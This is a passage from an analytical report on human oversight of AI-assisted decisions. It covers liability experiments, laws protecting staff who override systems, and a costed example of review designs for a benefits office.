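Experiments with mock jurors have tested part of the payoff argument. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each person read one of four versions of the case. An AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice.

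When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting it gave doctors no similar protection. The first result fits the payoff argument, but doctors who rejected advice to give standard care also departed from normal practice, and participants may have blamed them for both.

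*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) separates these more clearly. Participants considered a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The mistake was the same in every version, but the role of the AI changed. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient suing the radiologist.

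| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **The radiologist used no AI** | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| **The AI also missed it** | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| **The AI found it, but the radiologist did not** | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were clearly harsher on a radiologist who had contradicted a correct AI than on one who had agreed with a wrong one, by about 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 for the cancer. Most of this gap came from extra blame for contradicting the AI. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection compared with using no AI, and chance could explain those small differences.

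The experiment covered only missed diagnoses, not cases where a radiologist wrongly reports a cancer that the AI did not flag and sends a healthy patient for surgery. Participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together. In the brain-bleed version, participants were much less likely to side with the patient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A radiologist whose hospital measures the AI's errors may therefore find it easier to defend overruling it.

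Few overrides lead to a lawsuit, and an employee probably worries more often about her manager than about a jury. Studies of mock jurors cannot show how managers assign blame. The best related evidence is Albright's work on bail judges, who seem to use a system's lenient recommendations to protect themselves from blame.

### Other reasons for following the system

A low override rate may reflect good judgement rather than fear, because following the system is sometimes the right decision even when an output looks suspicious. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer suspects 60% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its correct ones. In 1,000 cases, she will suspect 30 wrong outputs and 95 correct ones. Only about a quarter of her suspicions are justified, so without further evidence she should usually follow the system.

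Workload can have the same effect. The EDPS describes social media moderators who have only seconds to judge whether a post flagged by software is harmful. A moderator with so little time may never form her own opinion, and so have no disagreement to suppress. For the same reason, the low override rate in Poland cannot show how much fear contributed.

Others may notice that something is wrong but lack the information to challenge it. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly had too little training to interpret a tool that predicts serious violence against a partner.

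A disagreement log that includes reviewers' first views can help an organisation narrow down why staff hold back. If those views rarely differ from the system's output, fear of overriding is unlikely to be the main problem, and the organisation should look at the system's accuracy and at the time and information reviewers have. If reviewers often disagree at first and then adopt the system's answer, they may be afraid, or they may have learned that the system is usually right. Checking whose answer was correct in those cases would help distinguish the two. If the reviewers' first answers were mostly correct, the reviewers are either too afraid or too trusting, and a confidential conversation with someone other than their manager may show which.

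## What protects staff who overrule a system?

A manager's promise not to punish overrides won't change the behavior of employees who doubt it. A legal right is harder to withdraw, but it helps employees only if it covers their jobs and they can show why their employer punished them. Few such rights exist. The European Union has adopted one for the staff of platform companies, a bill in the US Senate would create another for health workers, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have created a third on 30 September 2026.

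### The EU's rule for platform companies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) regulates platform work, which is paid work, such as delivering meals or driving passengers, that a company organises through an app or website using automated systems. The systems may assign jobs, set pay or recommend closing a courier's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee these decisions and must evaluate their effects at least every two years. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account.

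Article 10(2) requires platforms to give these overseers the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions. Those functions include evaluating the system and checking individual decisions, so the protection should cover an overseer who writes a critical evaluation. It probably also covers one who leaves a decision unchanged in good faith.

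The rule does not protect people who oversee systems at hospitals, banks or benefits offices. Even at a platform company, an overseer may struggle to use it, because the employer holds most of the records that would show why it dismissed her. Article 23 eases this problem for couriers and drivers: if they show facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for exercising their rights, the platform must prove it had another reason. But the article covers only "persons performing platform work", meaning those who do the work the platform organises, and this would not normally include an overseer at head office.

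The same wording limits Article 18, on compensation, and Article 22, on retaliation for complaints, so a courier who complains about an automated decision has clearer remedies than the overseer who reverses it.

Two other provisions may help the overseer. Article 21 lets courts order a platform to disclose evidence in proceedings about the Directive, which seem to include claims under Article 10(2). Article 24 applies the GDPR's highest maximum fine, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, to breaches of Article 10. However, a fine would not give the overseer her job back, and data protection authorities enforce Article 10 only on data protection matters and might not treat a dismissal as one.

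Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Until their state does so, overseers generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Governments could use the new laws to give overseers the same help with proof that couriers get. If they only copy the Directive's wording, the burden of proof will depend on each country's ordinary employment law.

### What the AI Act leaves out

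The EU's AI Act covers many more overseers but does not protect their jobs. Employers will have to give overseers of high-risk systems authority and support, and one could argue that an employer who dismisses them for overriding a system has given them neither. Even if a regulator agreed and fined the employer, the Act would not entitle the overseers to compensation or reinstatement. They would have to rely on national unfair-dismissal law, which is fairly strong in much of Europe but was mostly written before overriding software was an issue.

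The GDPR prohibits organisations from dismissing or penalising their data protection officers, who monitor how the organisation handles personal data, for performing their tasks. EU lawmakers could have used this rule as a model for the AI Act, but the Act has no similar rule for people who oversee AI systems. It does allow member states and collective agreements to give workers more protection.

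### The Right to Override Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), which Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 9 October 2025. The Senate sent it to the committee responsible for health and labour. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

It would cover licensed, registered and certified health professionals, including doctors who admit patients to a hospital but are not its employees. It would also cover professionals who decide for an insurer whether to pay for care, so a licensed case manager in naviHealth's position could have used it. The systems covered would range from machine learning to simple tools that apply clinical guidelines.

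The bill would require employers to have a policy that lets a professional override an output "in a timely manner" if she judges that this is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. A hospital would struggle to meet that condition if nurses first had to find a distant supervisor. The bill would also ban adverse employment actions because of such an override, including measures short of dismissal such as a poor appraisal, a more burdensome schedule, a retaliatory investigation or the loss of a promotion.

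Each employer would also need a committee on its AI systems, with at least as many non-managers as managers and with members from any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least every three months to review how the employer's policies were working. The employer would have to consider the committee's suggestions but could reject them.

Employers could not share data on how often a particular professional follows or departs from a system's outputs. The ban would also cover data on groups small enough for someone to identify individuals. It would make exceptions for legal proceedings and for telling patients about decisions in their care, and hospitals could still review how well the AI performs.

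This would make it harder for managers to rank staff by their override rates, but it could also make a disagreement log less useful. In the bail study, only individual results showed which judges were better. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a hospital's quality team could discuss a doctor's overrides with the head of her department. Giving each doctor her own results should be safe, and so should publishing results for large teams.

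Two federal departments would enforce the bill. The Department of Health and Human Services would deal with employers that lacked a proper policy or committee. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation and could impose penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. An employee could also sue. A court could award her up to three times her losses, plus legal fees and statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation over an override. It could also reinstate her while the case continued, which may matter most to someone who cannot wait two years for a judgment.

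### California's AB 2575

California's AB 2575 began as a broader bill than the one the legislature passed. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 21 April 2026, the earlier version prohibited employers from retaliating against a health worker for overriding a tool, asking to override it, or complying with a tool that the employer had provided or approved. The committee's version prohibited retaliation "based solely on" the worker's override of, or reliance on, a system's output. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, accepted the addition of "solely" as one of several amendments made in response to critics.

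The same amendments removed a ban on using technology to replace or limit professional judgement. They also added that the bill would not affect a worker's duty to meet the standard of care, the level of skill the law requires of a competent professional.

AB 2575 would also have removed a possible defense in lawsuits by patients. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that a later event, called a superseding cause, broke the link between its conduct and the harm. The bill would have stopped developers and users of clinical AI from arguing that a health worker's failure to override an output was such an event. California law already bars a related defense, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

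This clause would have only partly protected staff from the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest a failure takes the blame. Defendants could still have presented evidence that someone else shared the fault. Suppose a faulty tool recommended ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse gave it. The developer could not have claimed that her failure to notice ended its responsibility, but a jury could still have found her 30% at fault.

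National Nurses United (2026) argued that the clause would stop companies from scapegoating staff. Its California affiliate co-sponsored the bill with the state's labour federation. Opponents included the California Hospital Association, the Chamber of Commerce and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. The April version would also have required doctors' own practices to give staff detailed written information about each new tool at least 90 days before first using it for patient care.

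The opponents' coalition argued that this would burden tools with a long record of success, such as medication alerts, and leave clinicians less time for patients. TechNet, a technology trade group, and two other organisations objected to the ban on replacing judgement, pointing out that software for finding tumours in scans already replaces part of a radiologist's judgement, with large benefits. The committee's amendments met that objection and some of the objections about scope, but kept most of the disclosure rules. Those rules no longer appear in the summary of the final version on Digital Democracy, a website that tracks California bills.

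Governor Gavin Newsom gave different reasons for his veto. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new laws, reports that he considered the "solely" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The objections are connected because, to find that an override was the only reason for a dismissal, the Commissioner would have to reject every other reason the employer gave, including a claim that the override was bad medicine.

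Newsom's veto message did not discuss the clause on superseding causes, according to Azra Bihorac's blog post *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether he would accept that clause in a separate bill. Holland & Knight say he praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

He did sign AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires health facilities, clinics and doctors to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. Violating the law counts as unprofessional conduct, and the medical board and similar bodies enforce it. A hospital that disciplined every nurse who overrode its software would probably breach this duty. But Nonalgorithmic observes that the law does not settle what happens to a clinician who resists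 a system that her institution has bought and encourages everyone to use.

Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the governor did sign other rules limiting how employers may use AI to dismiss and monitor staff. One of them, SB 947, applies from July 2027 and prevents employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on software output. A person has to support the decision with other evidence, such as supervisors' reports. If a hospital used software that gave nurses lower scores for overriding a system too often, it could not dismiss a nurse for that score alone. The law would not stop a manager from punishing her without using such software.

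### How the three texts compare

| | EU Directive, Article 10(2) | US Right to Override Act | California AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Adopted; national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Bill introduced in October 2025 | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
| **Who is covered?** | People who oversee automated systems for digital labour platforms | Licensed, registered and certified health professionals | Workers who provide direct patient care |
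| **What is protected?** | Exercising the functions of an overseer | Overriding an output in line with the employer's required policy | Overriding an output or relying on it |
| **Who has to prove what?** | National law decides; Article 23 does not name overseers | In complaints to the Department of Labor, the worker shows that the override contributed, then the employer has to justify its action | The worker shows that the override or reliance was the only reason |
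| **What can the worker get?** | National law decides | Damages, legal fees and reinstatement, including while the case continues | A complaint to the Labor Commissioner, who would have enforced the ban |

The outcome of most cases could depend on the rules on proof. A hospital might dismiss a nurse a month after she overrode its software, and give both the override and her late paperwork as reasons. A naviHealth case manager described a similar dismissal.

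Under the "solely" standard, the nurse loses if the paperwork played any real part. Most employees have made some mistake that an employer could cite, so a careful employer could nearly always defeat such a claim.

The Senate bill borrows its standard from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The nurse would have to show only that the override contributed to her dismissal. The hospital would then lose unless it had clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the paperwork alone. It would probably fail to prove this if it had tolerated late paperwork from nurses who followed the software. The bill expressly applies this standard to complaints to the Department of Labor but not to private lawsuits, where a court might require her to prove more.

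A rule like the Directive's Article 23 would fall in between. The nurse would have to present facts that suggest retaliation, such as the short gap between the override and the dismissal. The hospital would then have to prove that its real reason was something else. It is a pity that the Directive does not give overseers this help, because records will usually show the override but not the employer's motive.

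### Protecting people who follow the system

The Senate bill protects staff who override a system, while AB 2575 would also have protected those who rely on its output. This difference affects how willing staff are to override. In the previous section's payoff example, a benefits reviewer loses 25 points for following a wrong output and 105 for overriding a correct one, including five for the extra work. A conscientious reviewer counts either mistake as 50 points worse.

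Suppose one law removes the 100-point penalty for overriding a correct output, and a broader law also removes the 25-point penalty for following a wrong one. The table shows how sure each reviewer would have to be that an output was wrong before she overrode it.

| | Reviewer who considers only herself | Conscientious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **No protection** | 84% | 69% |
| **Protection for overriding only** | 20% | 44% |
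| **Protection for both** | She never overrides | 55% |

If wrongly following the system and wrongly overriding it harm claimants equally, reviewers should override an output when they think it is less than 50% likely to be right. Protecting staff only when they override can make them override too readily. The self-interested reviewer would override an output she believed was 75% likely to be right, because her employer could still punish her for following it if it was wrong. The conscientious reviewer would also override slightly too readily.

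Protecting reviewers whether they follow or override the system brings a conscientious reviewer close to the best threshold for overriding. But it gives a selfish reviewer no reason to override, because following the system carries no penalty and overriding still takes effort.

No real law would remove every penalty. A nurse who follows a bad recommendation may still face a negligence claim or an angry family, and a manager can make someone's life unpleasant in ways that are hard to prove. The example still gives a reason to prefer AB 2575's approach on this point, despite the defects in its standard of proof.

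### Does protection shield poor judgement?

An employer might object that it has to answer for bad overrides and should be able to act against the people who make them. The bail study partly supports this objection, because most of the judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it did, and a rule that protected every override would also protect theirs.

The U.S. Senate bill would not protect professionals from malpractice or negligence claims over care they provided by overriding a system. AB 2575 would have kept the duty to meet the standard of care. Neither bill would have protected a doctor from responsibility to the patient if she ignored a correct allergy warning without checking the patient's record.

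But negligence law covers only part of the problem. A doctor's overrides could be wrong 60% of the time even if a competent colleague might have made any one of them. Her patients could not easily sue her, but her hospital would have good reason to worry. The Senate bill would let her override the system whenever she judged it appropriate, and would forbid the hospital from penalising her for it. The hospital could train her and show her the results, but it would have few options left if she carried on as before.

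AB 2575 would have given employers more room, because they could have argued that they were responding to poor care and not solely to an override, but this also made its protection for staff weak. Any rule that makes it harder for employers to invent excuses will also make it harder for them to deal with real incompetence, and loosening the rule to fix that will make excuses easier to invent.

European law on data protection officers offers a possible middle course. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that member states may allow employers to dismiss these officers only for serious cause, as German law does, provided employers can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or fails to do the job properly. National courts could take a similar view of overseers under the platform directive, though they are not obliged to.

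An employer can also avoid much of the conflict by judging each reviewer on a random sample of all her decisions, so that accepting a wrong output counts against her as much as rejecting a correct one. The employer could then act on a persistently poor record without treating any single override as an offence. The sample would need to be fairly large, because a reviewer who got 12 of 100 checked decisions wrong could plausibly have a true error rate from about 7% to 20%.

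### Overriding is different from whistleblowing

Many countries protect whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to their employer, a regulator or sometimes the public. Overriding a system is usually an ordinary part of the job, and a nurse who rejects a recommendation for one patient may have nothing to report. If her manager then threatens everyone who overrides the software and she tells a regulator, she becomes a whistleblower.

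Whistleblower laws tend to protect staff better for reporting a breach than for overruling a system. Under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, if someone shows that she reported a breach and then suffered a penalty, it is presumed that the two are connected unless her employer proves otherwise. The AI Act extends this directive to reports of breaches of the Act. From December 2027, an overseer of a hiring tool could therefore have more protection for reporting that her employer gives her no real authority than for any override she made.

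California has a similar gap. State law bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, and presumes retaliation if the facility knew of the complaint and penalised the employee within 120 days. After the veto of AB 2575, a nurse who overrides a dangerous recommendation might be wise to file a complaint about the tool as well.

The Senate bill would protect both whistleblowing and overrides, but with different statutory damages for retaliation. Damages for retaliating against a whistleblower would range from $10,000 to $100,000, and that maximum is five times the maximum for retaliating over an override. The difference might be justified because a report can expose a fault affecting thousands of patients, while an override may help only one. But overrides are far more common, and they prevent harm that reports often address only afterwards.

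Whistleblowing is also a lot to ask of someone who disagrees with a score. To be protected, they may have to believe on reasonable grounds that their employer has broken the law, and a system can give a bad recommendation without anyone breaking the law. Colleen Taylor first raised her objections to Robodebt inside her department. Most disagreements should go no further than that, and an employer that protects staff who object internally will have fewer whistleblowers later.

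### What employers can do without a statute

An employer can protect its overseers without a new law by adding a clause to their contracts. In it, the employer promises not to dismiss, discipline or mark down anyone for a decision made in good faith, within their authority and on the information they had, even if the system later proves right. That last condition matters because an override that turns out well needs little protection. The clause should also protect staff who follow the system, on the same terms.

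A good-faith clause will achieve little if other rules contradict it. Such a clause would not have made it safe for naviHealth's case managers to miss their target. An employer should check its targets, bonuses and appraisal forms for anything that penalises disagreement. It should also name someone outside the overseer's line of management to settle disputes, because a manager who gave the overseer a low rating is poorly placed to judge the reasons for it.

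The legal value of the promise varies. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss people without giving a reason. Courts may not enforce a general statement in a staff handbook, so a signed contract is safer.

**Collective agreements**, which unions negotiate for a whole workforce, can protect an employee who could not afford to sue, because the union can enforce them on the employee's behalf. In the United States, they commonly let the employer discipline staff only for "just cause" and allow the union to take a dispute to an independent arbitrator. The two sides could agree that an honest override does not count as just cause. They could also choose an arbitrator with clinical experience, or have a panel of clinicians advise the arbitrator, which would address Newsom's concern about expertise. The Senate bill would leave such agreements in force, and the European Union directive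 tells governments to encourage collective bargaining in platform work, including over workers' rights regarding algorithms. However, most employees have no union.

American aviation has had a system for **non-punitive reporting** since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people are not reporting themselves to the body that could take away their licence. The regulator also generally waives its penalties for someone who files a report within ten days of breaking a rule. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people the regulator has penalised in the previous five years.

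An employer could copy this division of roles by having a safety team, an outside body or a union collect reports about an AI system and pass on the lessons without names. Staff could then report cases where they followed an output they believed was wrong. Those cases never appear in a list of overrides, and people have little reason to admit to them if their manager will read the report.

The best-known evidence that such protection increases reporting comes from Denmark. In 2001 the Danish parliament gave air traffic controllers immunity for most incidents they reported and made the reports strictly confidential. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international safety group.

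An increase of that size is unlikely to be chance, and incidents themselves had presumably not become 60 times as common. But the law also made it an offence not to report an incident, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to immunity. More reports let people fix problems they would otherwise not have known about, but they do not necessarily mean safer flights.

A 1996 study of eight American hospital units offers similar evidence. The researcher Amy Edmondson found more recorded drug errors in units where nurses felt able to discuss mistakes openly. She concluded that these nurses were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. With so few units and no random assignment, the study cannot rule out other explanations.

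Neither example involves overriding a machine. A controller who reports an incident describes something that has already happened, whereas an overseer has to decide while the outcome is still uncertain. Protection would probably make the overseer more willing to disagree, but nobody appears to have tested with an AI system whether she would also be right more often.

**Authority to stop work** protects people who think the problem goes beyond a single case. Any worker on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team cannot solve the problem in time. Many oil and construction companies let anyone halt a job that looks unsafe. EU safety law gives narrower protection. Employers may not penalise workers who leave their posts because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, or who act to prevent it when they cannot reach a supervisor, unless they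 acted carelessly.

Staff should have a written right to suspend an AI system without waiting for a manager. If a recruiter paused a scoring tool, the remaining applications would wait or go to a person. The rule should state who can restart the system and require that person to record why. Otherwise, a manager can quietly restart it, and the person who suspended it looks like a nuisance.

Such a rule might have helped Tenille Collins, the director who said she switched off Robodebt's automatic debt-raising step. She would have had written authority to do so, and anyone who switched it back on would have had to give a signed reason. The department would then have had a record of who knew about the problem in December 2016 and chose to continue. The rule could not have guaranteed a better decision, and her superior might have been just as angry.

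## How do the four measures fit together in one organisation, and what do they cost?

An employer can adopt all four measures without waiting for a law, but it has to pay for its reviewers' time. Each measure works badly without the others, and a benefits office that handles 10,000 AI-assisted cases a month shows how they fit together. All its figures are invented, because no organisation appears to have published how long its reviewers need to judge a case well.

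### Setting up the office

The office uses a tool that asks claimants for missing documents and reduces payments when incomes rise. It is wrong in 4% of cases of each kind, which adds up to 400 errors a month. The office sorts the cases into three reversibility classes and gives each class a delegation mode.

| | Easy to undo | Costly to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical case** | Asking for a missing document | Reducing a payment to someone with savings | Reducing a payment to someone behind on rent |
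| **Cases a month** | 7,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| **Harm per mistake** | £20 | £250 | £5,200 |
| **Delegation mode** | The tool decides | The tool decides after two weeks' notice, unless the claimant or a reviewer objects | A reviewer records her own view, sees the tool's output and decides |
| **If no one responds** | The request goes out | The reduction takes effect | The payment stays the same |
| **What staff review** | 150 random cases | 250 objections and 150 random cases | Every case |
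| **Minutes per review** | 4 | 12 | 40 |

The two weeks' notice costs the office nothing, because it pays monthly and can announce a reduction before the next payday. Most reductions in the middle reversibility class take effect without staff reading them, so an office in the EU would probably need a law authorising such automated decisions.

A full-time reviewer costs £4,000 a month and has 100 hours for cases after leave, meetings and training. She corrects half of the mistakes she reviews and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct outputs. In the middle reversibility class, 50 of the 100 claimants affected by a mistake object in time, and so do 200 people whose reductions are correct.

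### Three designs compared

The office could review every case, review cases by class as in the table above, or check only a random 5% of cases after the decisions have taken effect.

| | Review everything | Review by class | Sample only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hours of review a month** | 1,300 | 423 | 65 |
| **Full-time reviewers** | 13 | 4.2 | 0.65 |
| **Monthly cost** | £52,000 | £16,900 | £2,600 |
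| **Mistakes corrected, out of 400** | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| **Correct outputs overturned** | 96 | 10 | 5 |
| **Harm avoided** | £67,300 | £58,700 | At most £3,400 |

Reviewing by class corrects only a fifth as many mistakes as reviewing everything, but it avoids 87% as much harm with about a third of the staff. The 20 mistakes among people behind on rent cause more than three-quarters of all the harm, and both designs review all those cases. Reviewing everything would avoid another £8,600 of harm, but it would cost an extra £35,100 in wages and overturn many more correct outputs.

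The sample is a cheap and useful way to measure how often the tool is wrong, but it protects claimants very little. Staff see only 25 of the 500 most serious cases, and they see those too late to prevent the first harm.

The disagreement log adds about 77 hours of work a month if staff spend two minutes on an entry for each of the 1,050 cases they review, a second person judges 50 of the hard-to-undo cases blind, and staff follow up 100 outcomes at five minutes each. This costs about £3,100 a month and raises the total to five full-time reviewers.

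The number of cases in the highest class has the most effect on staffing, because those cases take up 333 of the 423 hours. If 500 cases moved there from the middle class, bringing the total to 1,000, the office would need 7.4 reviewers, not counting the disagreement log. Doubling the random checks in the lowest class would add only ten hours.

Whether the money is well spent depends mostly on how many mistakes the reviewers catch in that class. Their work on it costs about £13,300 a month, so they have to prevent at least three of the 20 mistakes to pay for themselves. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists graded only a fifth of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. At that rate, the reviewers here would catch four mistakes, one more than the minimum.

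### What breaks when a measure is missing

If the office had no reversibility classes and told its five reviewers to review every case, they would have three minutes for each. Polish counsellors worked under similar pressure. If the reviewers then caught 10% of mistakes instead of 50%, they would prevent about £13,500 of harm, less than a quarter of what they prevent when they review by class.

Without a written delegation mode, the software's default setting may determine what happens to unanswered cases. With five reviewers, each handles about 100 hard-to-undo cases a month. If one is ill for two weeks, her manager may believe that her cases are waiting for her return. If the software releases them instead, about 50 people behind on rent will lose money without anyone having read their files, and about two of those reductions will be mistakes.

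The office can use the log to check whether it chose the right classes and modes. If claimants it recorded as having savings later fall behind on rent, it has put people in the wrong class. If reviewers in the highest class almost always give up their first view when they see the tool's output, the office is paying them for decisions that the tool mostly makes. Without the log, the office would not know whether its reviewers catch half of the mistakes or a tenth.

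The log is accurate only if staff fill it in honestly. If reviewers in the highest class are afraid of their manager and hold back half of their correct overrides, claimants suffer another £26,000 of harm a month. The log then contains five confirmed mistakes instead of ten, so the tool appears to have improved. A manager who trusts the log may cut the time for each review or move cases into a lower class, which makes the problem worse. Blind second reviews give some protection, but the second reviewer works for the same employer and may be just as afraid.

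People Managing People recommends classifying decisions first, then naming the delegation mode, then recording disagreements. Protection for staff should be in place before the first log entry, because an office cannot later recover disagreements that people kept to themselves in the early months.

### Using more than one person

For critical decisions, the EDPS suggests the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first person's decision. The second person can see the first decision and confirm or challenge it, which the EDPS says suits cases where there is time to reflect. Alternatively, the two can judge the case separately, which it says reduces the influence of the first judgement.

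The benefit of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the 20 serious mistakes, and their judgements are independent. If either can reject the tool's output, they catch 15, but they also overturn nearly twice as many correct outputs as one reviewer would. If both must agree to reject it, they catch only five, fewer than the ten one reviewer would catch alone. Sending disagreements to a third person of the same ability brings the total back to ten, so the third person needs more time or better evidence than the first two had to improve on a single reviewer.

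A second reviewer for all 500 cases would cost another £13,300 a month. Under the first rule, she would prevent up to £26,000 of additional harm, but only if she notices mistakes that her colleague misses. Two people with the same training, reading the same file, may well miss the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the human testers stopped only six commands that the automated check had allowed.

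Two reviewers can also influence each other for the worse. In a laboratory study by the economist Jan Schikora, pairs who decided together in a bribery game behaved more corruptly than individuals, although the EDPS cites the study in support of the four-eyes principle. Bribery is a different problem from missing a mistake in a benefits file, but the result is still a reason to keep the two reviewers apart until both have recorded a decision.

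The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) applies this suspicion to oversight as a whole. His "institutionalised distrust" means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be mistaken, biased or self-interested. According to the EDPS, he proposes six principles. An organisation should justify in writing why it uses a system, give each overseeing body a narrow mandate, and disclose how its oversight works and how well that oversight performed in tests. Several people should share decisions, and supervisory posts should rotate or have a fixed term. People affected by a decision should be able to challenge it in court.

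Disclosure would probably change the benefits office most. If it had to publish the share of mistakes its reviewers catch, it would have to measure that share and would find it harder to present a token check as a real one.

Rotation is more difficult because it removes people once they have become good at the job. If a new reviewer catches a quarter of the mistakes in her first three months and half after that, replacing everyone once a year lowers the average from 50% to about 44%. In the highest class, this would add about £6,500 of harm a month. Fixed terms make more sense for auditors, who may become too friendly with the reviewers they audit, and the EDPS gives auditors and review panels as its examples.

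The EDPS adds that institutionalised distrust may fail in an organisation whose norms are biased. If everyone in the office believes that people behind on rent are careless with money, a second reviewer or a new auditor will probably believe it too.

### Are people the bottleneck?

Human checks slow work down as well as adding to the wage bill. According to People Managing People, the management writer Jurgen Appelo argues that mandatory human checkpoints turn people into bottlenecks, so the whole operation moves at the pace of its slowest member. Programmers already have this problem, because agents write code faster than people can inspect it, as *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* observes. A paper by Anthropic staff, described in Surfing Complexity's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that the company's agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

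The blog also points out that the paper does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little. The objection is much stronger when a person is waiting, because a claimant without a first payment could go hungry.

In the benefits office, holding proposed reductions in a queue for review protects claimants but costs the office money. Reviewing a case in the highest class saves an average of £77 after wages. Each reduction is worth about £600 a month, and if a correct one misses payday, the office may never recover the money. If more than about one in seven cases missed payday, these losses would exceed the savings from review. This comparison assumes that overpaying someone by £1 is as bad as £1 of harm to a tenant, which many people would dispute. Even so, an office that insists on human review has to hire enough reviewers to keep up.

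Removing the check would end the queue but leave someone responsible for decisions that nobody had read. People Managing People contrasts Appelo's worry about the person who is in the way with the EDPS's worry about the person who is "present and powerless". It argues that removing checkpoints can solve the first problem while making the second worse. The manager of the sample-only office would face the second problem, being answerable for 500 serious decisions a month after seeing 25.

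Some writers prefer to slow the machine down. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in February 2026 that code review had become the bottleneck and that one option is to limit incoming work. He also argues that if machines cannot be accountable, people need to understand what the machines produce. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists deliberate bottlenecks among the ways to control agents, including review delays, approval by several people and limits on how fast an agent can act.

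In *Humans Are the Bottleneck*, Appelo describes writing an article with several AI tools. He still does some of the checking himself, revising the draft and rereading the whole text.

The objection holds for most of the benefits office's work, and reviewing by class already lets 8,950 of the 10,000 cases through without human review. For people behind on rent, a second look is worth a wait of a few days, and the office could keep the queue short by limiting how many reductions the tool proposes each week.

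### Reviewing the boundary

The division of work between the tool and the reviewers will not stay right for long, because the tool, the claimants and the staff all change. The office therefore needs to review it regularly.

How often to hold a review depends partly on how quickly evidence builds up. In the office's lowest class, the 150 random checks each month will include about six mistakes, and the reviewers will notice about three. If the tool's error rate doubled, they would notice about six. But even at the normal rate they would notice six or more about once a year by chance, so one bad month is weak evidence of a change. Over three months, they would notice about nine mistakes at the normal rate and about 18 at the doubled rate. If the office investigated whenever the three-month total reached 15, it would detect a doubling about four times in five and have a false alarm in about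 one three-month period in 25. A review every three months therefore suits this class, as long as staff can call an earlier one when the tool changes or something serious goes wrong.

The boundary can also move without anyone deciding to move it. MIT CISR reports that marketing teams at One NZ first used agents to create content, which staff could easily correct. The teams are now developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish, which the researchers say turns a low-risk use into a high-risk one. A review should therefore compare what the system does now with what the written delegation mode allows.

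The office should also decide in advance what evidence would justify giving the tool more freedom. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to save money can treat a few months without reported problems as proof that the tool no longer needs checking.

### Who uses these measures

Canada's federal government has some of the most developed rules linking reversibility to human involvement. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated systems into four impact levels. In its 2024 version, the effects of Level I decisions are typically "reversible and brief", while those of Level IV are "irreversible and perpetual". Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The higher levels also require more training, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

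Reversibility has less influence on the level than these descriptions suggest. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026) uses 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The 20 questions about impact, which include reversibility, are worth at most 52. A project that scored all 52 and nothing elsewhere would reach 31%, which is Level II, so the software could still decide alone. An irreversible effect is therefore not enough by itself to require a human decision, although real projects also score points in other areas.

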